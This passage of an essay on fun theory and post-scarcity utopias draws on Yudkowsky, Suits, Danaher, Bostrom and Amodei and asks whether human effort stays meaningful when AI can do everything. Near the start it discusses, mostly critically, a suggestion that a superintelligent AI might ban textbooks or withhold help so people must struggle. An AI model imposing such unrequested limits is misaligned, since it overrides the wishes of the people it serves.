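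Her main complaint is that if an AI could get her out of a difficulty but makes her struggle instead, she will resent it, as she resented busywork at school. She plans to try making butter one day, but is glad it isn't a compulsory step in making scrambled eggs. Unless the designers deceive everyone, people who can't have something will know that this is "somebody's fault". Her objection therefore applies to Yudkowsky's steady rules too. Everyone would know that someone had chosen these improved rules, so people could resent them in a way they don't resent gravity, which nobody chose.

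Yudkowsky can partly answer this objection. Alicorn is right that somebody chooses artificial limits, but once a superintelligence exists, giving people everything they ask for is also somebody's decision. A person who finds that the open corridor has spoiled her life's work can blame the designers as well.

Her last point is that people vary more than lawmakers expect. Yudkowsky's ninth law is that improvements should come as pleasant surprises, and she responds only with a scream. When a reader called her an anomaly, another answered that people who are anomalous in some way aren't rare, so most of the laws might horrify somebody.

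### Quests, rulebooks and getting what you want

Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody was proposing to enforce the laws. He said the sequence trains readers to notice flaws in proposed utopias and is "emphatically NOT" a set of rules for an AI. He thought any short list of rules would go wrong, so a builder should give the AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be. This is a good answer to the fear of a rulebook, and Nesov agrees with Alicorn that lists of laws are inadequate, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when she asks for a flute. Her fear also had some basis, because in *Devil's Offers* Yudkowsky suggested that an AI in charge of the world might be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields so that people had to do their own science, although he added that he was drifting into plots for novels.

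Rolf Andreassen replied that getting everything you want "is not necessarily a proper utopia". This is generally true, since people often want things that disappoint them. But another reader answered that a utopia that withholds what you want must at least give you something better. Andreassen would need to show that Alicorn is better off whittling first, and he gives no reason to think so.

Will Sawin suggested, perhaps jokingly, that people should complete a singing quest to get access to flutes. Sniffnoy objected that this still makes people do something largely unrelated before they can do what they want, and that the best flautists might never qualify if they sang badly. Sawin then proposed fitting the rules to each person, so that someone who only wants to play the flute would get one at the start and earn all her other rewards by playing.

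Sawin's revised version answers Sniffnoy's objection but loses the advantage of steady rules. The AI has to study a person to fit a quest to her, and then arrange her life around what it finds. Yudkowsky proposed rules that are the same for everyone to avoid that kind of attention.

### Limits people set for themselves

Bugmaster suggested as a compromise that people should be free to limit their own powers temporarily, but that nobody should impose limits on them. A climber could switch off her flying device to go up a mountain, knowing that she could switch it on again at any moment. Alicorn agreed.

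The proposal removes the resentment, because only the climber can refuse herself help. But the flying device is equivalent to the corridor in Yudkowsky's game. According to his seventeenth law, having it with her at every step makes the climb feel less real even if she never uses it, though how much less is uncertain. People already walk up mountains that have a railway to the top, and the *Skyrim* player enjoyed the hard setting even though the easy one was a few clicks away. For people like them, Bugmaster's limits would probably be good enough.

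Other people would give in. Yudkowsky worries about worlds in which a single failure of resolve can do permanent damage, according to a summary reproduced by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*. Readers of the original essay suggested protections. One pointed to the "Werewolf Contracts" in John C. Wright's novels, in which a person appoints someone to keep them away from addictions and harmful changes to their own mind, by force if necessary. Hanson agreed that a single decision could guard against all later weakness. Another reader objected that the person could always cancel the contract.

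A delay would deal with that objection. If cancelling takes two days, the climber can still change her mind, but one bad hour on a cold ridge won't be enough to make her cancel. She gives up Bugmaster's "moment's notice" but keeps his principle that nobody else sets the limit. Someone working on a proof could similarly ask the AI to withhold the answer for a month.

A delay won't make her forget that help exists. If she slips, she will expect the AI to catch her, and few people would ask it not to. This is Yudkowsky's second danger, and he has ruled out lying as a solution. She can still risk something smaller than her life, such as the day she spent climbing. His twenty-fourth law describes roughly such a world, where a mistake with a hot stove may cause a painful blister but a moment's inattention never puts anyone in a wheelchair for life.

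Online games already have stakes of this size. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018) is a former player's account of *EverQuest*, in which players could lose hours of progress by dying and spent a long time travelling and waiting for rare items. The player came to see these chores as part of the fun, mainly because they brought people together, and thought that *World of Warcraft*, a later game, had spoiled something by removing the work. A pair of magic boots showed effort and skill only as long as nobody could get them without the work. This is a problem for Bugmaster, because a limit one person sets privately does not protect the boots' value. But a group could agree on shared limits, as players do when they join the same game, and anyone who disliked the limits could leave.

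The player also regretted choosing a character who could manage alone instead of one who was nearly useless without a group. This fits Alicorn's point about what people do for each other better than it fits self-reliance. But it is one person's memory of an important time in their life, and the player admits that someone born five years later might feel the same about *World of Warcraft*. Players who hated the travelling and waiting had good reason to quit, and are unlikely to have written fondly about the game.

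## Achievement and purpose when human effort is not needed

*EverQuest* players put up with long journeys that the game's designers could have left out. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), published thirty years before "Living By Your Own Strength", the philosopher Bernard Suits explained why anyone would want such obstacles. The book retells Aesop's fable about the ant who works all summer and the grasshopper who plays and then starves, but in Suits's version the Grasshopper is right.

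### The Grasshopper's utopia

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his longer definition in full. It has four parts, which golf illustrates. The goal is to get a ball into a hole, and the permitted means are the clubs. The rules forbid easier means, such as carrying the ball over and dropping it in. The golfer accepts those rules because there would be no golf without them, and Suits calls this acceptance the "lusory attitude". Someone who drops the ball in by hand has put a ball in a hole but hasn't won at golf. A cheat may still collect the prize money, but in that case her goal was the money rather than a win.

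This is a good reply to Udell, who said that studying is masochism once an AI can supply the knowledge. A golfer doesn't put up with the slow way of getting the ball into the hole for the sake of the result, because without it she would have no game to play. A weaver who wants to weave is no more irrational than the golfer if she turns down the superintelligence's basket, though she should take it if she only wants a basket.

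Suits also argues that play is what work is for. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival. They want to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, so work that succeeded completely would remove the need for work. Nobody needs to work in Suits's utopia. Anyone who wants a house just thinks of one and mind-reading machines build it, according to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the legal scholar John Danaher. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell says the inhabitants travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it. Then they take up their ancestors' jobs as games, building houses by hand for the challenge and doing science for its own sake.

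Suits doubted that this would satisfy them. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, the utopians decide that if their lives are "merely games", they are hardly worth living. They talk themselves into believing that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, persuade others, and then outlaw the alternative. In the end everyone believes carpentry and science are vitally necessary, and they live much as people do now.

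Yudkowsky's thought of banning textbooks is uncomfortably close to the middle of that story, although he would not accept the false beliefs at the end. But the utopians didn't need false beliefs. A house can mean more to the woman who built it even if she knows that building it herself didn't make it a better house. The utopians mistakenly thought that an activity has to be necessary to be worth a large part of a life. Suits feared that most people would make the same mistake, and he may have been right.

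*Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, a doctoral thesis (Yorke, 2019), identifies a problem earlier in the argument. Suits asks his readers to picture a culture in which nobody does anything as a means to something else. Yorke argues that people today can't imagine such a culture, so they can't know what its games would be like and have no good reason to believe that playing them is the "ideal of existence". This is a strong objection to the claim that games are the best possible life, but a much weaker one to the claim that people with no needs would still enjoy games, since plenty of people already enjoy games they don't need to play.

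Yorke also points out that, for Suits, a game that someone has to play isn't really a game. Golf is voluntary today because the golfer could be doing something else worthwhile. If games were the only escape from an eternity of boredom, playing them would be less clearly voluntary.

### Danaher's two utopias

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people most of the time. He is more worried about machines taking over the rest of life. He lists five threats from automation: it could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, distract people, manipulate them, and make them passive recipients of well-being.

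Automation could block achievement by making a person's skill unnecessary to the result. When a chemist spends five years finding a drug, patients get better because of her skill and effort. But if an AI finds the drug and she only starts the search, hardly any of the result depends on her abilities, because anyone could have started it. The patients do just as well, or better because the drug arrives sooner. By Yudkowsky's standard for urgent problems, she should still use the AI, and she will be right to feel that the cure isn't her achievement.

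Danaher's worry about opacity is closer to Yudkowsky's complaint. Danaher says that automation may bring a new era of "techno-superstition", in which people live among machines they don't understand. He is right to list this separately from lost achievement, because the chemist could learn exactly how the AI's drug works and still not have discovered it.

Danaher compares two ways people could respond when their effort is no longer needed. In the cyborg utopia, they merge with machines so that they can still make a difference in the real world. Danaher defends this idea at length but concludes that its practical and ethical risks make it less attractive than it first appears. It would also do little to address Yudkowsky's complaint unless people understood their own implants.

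In the virtual utopia, which Danaher prefers, people let machines run the world and pursue their goals in worlds that technology creates and sustains. He admits that this looks like giving up. Part of his defence is that much of what people call either real or virtual is already both. A football league, for instance, exists only because people agree on its rules, but people still treat winning a match as a real event.

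Yudkowsky's twelfth law in *31 Laws of Fun* counts against virtual worlds where nothing carries over, but Danaher doesn't need to defend those. Yudkowsky says that playing one great video game after another "does not make a life story", because the episodes have no lasting consequences. A reader made the good point that he was assuming nothing could carry over from one virtual experience to the next, when people could learn from them, talk about them, and compete or cooperate in them. Members of a chess club, for example, play one game after another, and their rivalries and friendships can last for forty years.

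Virtual worlds could restore achievement, since a player's success can depend on her own skill. But the world would remain just as opaque, because she would constantly depend on machinery she probably could not understand, much less build.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. People can also change human nature as they like.

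Even then, not everyone will have everything they want, and people may go on wanting things that their own efforts can no longer help them get. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. However rich the world becomes, one of them will be disappointed. If AI does every job better and more cheaply than a person, he can't improve his chances by working.

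Most writing about automation concerns jobs. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, nature, art, sport and conversation could deal with it. "Deep redundancy" is worse because it affects the hobbies too. People also do much of what they do in their free time for instrumental reasons, meaning for what it brings about.

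Exercise shows how this happens. Suppose a woman runs to stay healthy, to look fit, to lift her mood, and because she likes running. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots can condition her body while she sleeps, so running makes her no healthier or fitter than she would be without it, and a pill can lift her mood. Her only remaining reason is that she likes running. She has to find out whether that is enough to keep her running, and some people in her position would learn that they had loved being fit rather than running itself.

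Learning would also no longer take effort if an AI could edit knowledge directly into the brain. An AI could even take over parenting. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's case of an AI nanny that is emotionally responsive, enriching, and "flawed in all the right ways". The runner who turns down the robots disadvantages only herself, but if a child would be better off with the nanny, a parent who insists on doing the job disadvantages the child. Suits's account of games doesn't justify that choice, because nobody should make a child's upbringing harder for the sake of the challenge.

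Bostrom compares people to insects, whose hard outer skeletons give their soft parts shape. Having to earn the rent and brush one's teeth shapes a human life in a similar way, and he asks what would happen to people's souls without these demands.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom's answer begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He then attaches it to something worth experiencing, such as beauty or the understanding of a truth. Neither requires anybody to do anything, so he adds autotelic activities, which people do for their own sake. People can make more of these possible by adopting artificial purposes, which are goals they take up to have something to strive for. His example, like Suits's, is golf. He points out that the golfer's goal has to include using only clubs, and that people in a solved world would similarly have to adopt goals that rule out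 asking the AI.

Some people will feel that such goals are fake, since the golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole. Bostrom therefore looks for purposes that people don't invent for themselves. Suppose Ann cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants Ann to sing at his wedding. An AI that sang more beautifully would not give Ben what he wants, so Ann still has a real reason to sing. Bostrom thinks that traditions work like this on a larger scale, because a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its tradition going.

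He also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. Worries about disease and injustice now obscure these values, as sunlight hides the stars. People without those worries might give them much more weight, and he thinks they would be right to.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls some of this "a little gimmicky". For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber somebody to save. The complaint is fair about that scheme, and Bostrom concedes that his two-person example is a bit hokey. It is less fair about the wedding. Ben wants Ann to sing because she is his friend, and he didn't adopt that wish to keep her busy. People have long had wishes like that about weddings.

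But Bostrom's own assumptions are a problem even for the wedding example. If people can change their desires at will, Ben could remove his wish as soon as Ann found it a burden, or Ann could stop caring. Her purpose would then last only as long as both of them chose to keep it. That may be enough, since friendships already depend on people continuing to choose them. But such purposes are less solid than those created by hunger or winter, which persist whether or not people want them to.

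The same reviewer doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly what a weightlifter would lift in two years, and the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. This would spoil weightlifting for spectators, but it would matter less to someone who only wants to lift more than she could last year. Most people who enter a marathon already know they won't win and can guess their time fairly closely.

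Hammerton raises a more basic objection. Bostrom suggests that even if lives in his utopia had less meaning, their pleasure and beauty might make up for it. But he doesn't say how much each of these things counts towards a good life, so we can't tell whether they would. He does offer a theory on which people can have meaningful lives by loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it, but he doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, for example, holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. On his theory, the inhabitants of a solved world would lack an essential part of meaning however much they enjoyed themselves.

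This objection succeeds against anyone who takes the book as proof that life in a solved world would be good overall. Bostrom says in the interview that he wants to prepare people who may one day have to decide what the future should be like, not to sell a utopia. But they will have to weigh meaning against pleasure, and he doesn't say how. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia* was annoyed that the fictional lecturer runs out of time on page 427 before answering the main question.

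Other readers have trouble picturing the place. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer wished for a story set there but wasn't sure one could be written. *Book Review*, a review on LessWrong, is dismissive of readers whose objection amounts to "I can't imagine". That is reasonable when readers doubt that the technology could exist, because what people can't imagine has been a poor guide to what can be built. But Yorke's argument about Suits applies to Bostrom too. If the case for a way of life depends on people finding it attractive when they imagine it, their failure to imagine it weakens the case.

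### Being needed and understanding

In "Living By Your Own Strength," Yudkowsky complains that people depend on things they don't understand. Bostrom raises a different problem, which is that people have no need to act. The same machines could cause both problems, so they often occur together, but a person could solve either one without solving the other.

A nurse in a modern hospital doesn't have Bostrom's problem, because her patients need her and some would die if she stayed at home. But she works all day with scanners, drugs and software that she could not make and only partly understands, so she lives largely by other people's strength. A potter in Bostrom's world might be in the opposite position. She digs her own clay, built her own kiln and knows why a pot cracks if it dries too fast, but nobody needs her pots because anyone can have a better one for free.

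Making people understand their tools would therefore not give them a purpose. Learning how everything around them works might occupy them for a very long time. But if they did it only for the sake of it, it would be what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose, and brain editing could give them the same understanding overnight. Giving people a purpose would not make them self-reliant either. Ben would be just as pleased if Ann sang at the wedding through a microphone whose workings she had never thought about.

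Elsewhere in the sequence, Yudkowsky does worry about people being unnecessary, particularly when he complains about the Culture's Minds. He wants a future without either problem. The potter is closer to what he asks for in "Living By Your Own Strength", and the nurse is closer to what Bostrom fears losing.

### When the machine is already better

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. He enjoys getting better at a video game or cycling faster up a mountain, although other people are far better at both. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, not economic labour. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), he writes that society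 will have to break the link between producing economic value and self-worth.

Amodei is right that people can live happily with being outclassed, but being outclassed differs from being unnecessary. A village doctor isn't bothered that there are better doctors in the capital, because her patients still need her. A superintelligence would be available in the village too, so they would no longer need her. Amodei's example of cycling up a mountain is an easier case, because nobody was relying on him to reach the top.

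Chess gives Suits's view some limited support. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Yet people still play chess online in enormous numbers, and they still want to know who the human champion is. Tournaments forbid players to consult a computer during a game, as Suits would expect, because in his view a player who did so would not really be playing.

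However, professional players now prepare by using computers to find strong opening moves, which they then memorise. A player who understands why a move works has made it part of her own strength. If she only remembers it, she is using borrowed strength and may not know how to reply when her opponent does something unexpected. Memorising moves is within the rules, so banning computers from the playing hall protects the contest but doesn't ensure that players understand their moves.

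Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, reacted very differently. He lost four games out of five to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Amodei's argument is little comfort to someone like Lee, who had been the best, or close to it, and valued the game partly for that reason. Other professionals kept playing after the same defeat. His retirement shows that a superior machine can ruin an activity for someone who cares about being the best, though such people are rare in any field.

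Mathematicians met an early version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer worked through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. William Thurston wrote in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians wanted a proof people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about a theorem people know only because they have been told it. The search for understanding gives mathematicians something to do after a machine has settled a question, but it offers less to those who most want to settle the question themselves.

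All of these people had other needs to meet. Chess professionals earn a living from the game, amateurs go to work in the morning, and Lee still had a family and a future to think about after he retired. Their experience is good evidence about whether one activity can stay worthwhile when a machine does it better, but poor evidence about a life in which machines do every activity better. Practical needs still gave the rest of their lives the hard outer skeleton that Bostrom describes.

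The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that people with nothing they have to do could live like a stereotypical British aristocrat, who reads the paper, drinks tea, plays games and is probably quite happy. But even the aristocrat has a dog to walk. In Bostrom's world a machine could do that too, so he would be needed only if the dog preferred to go with him.
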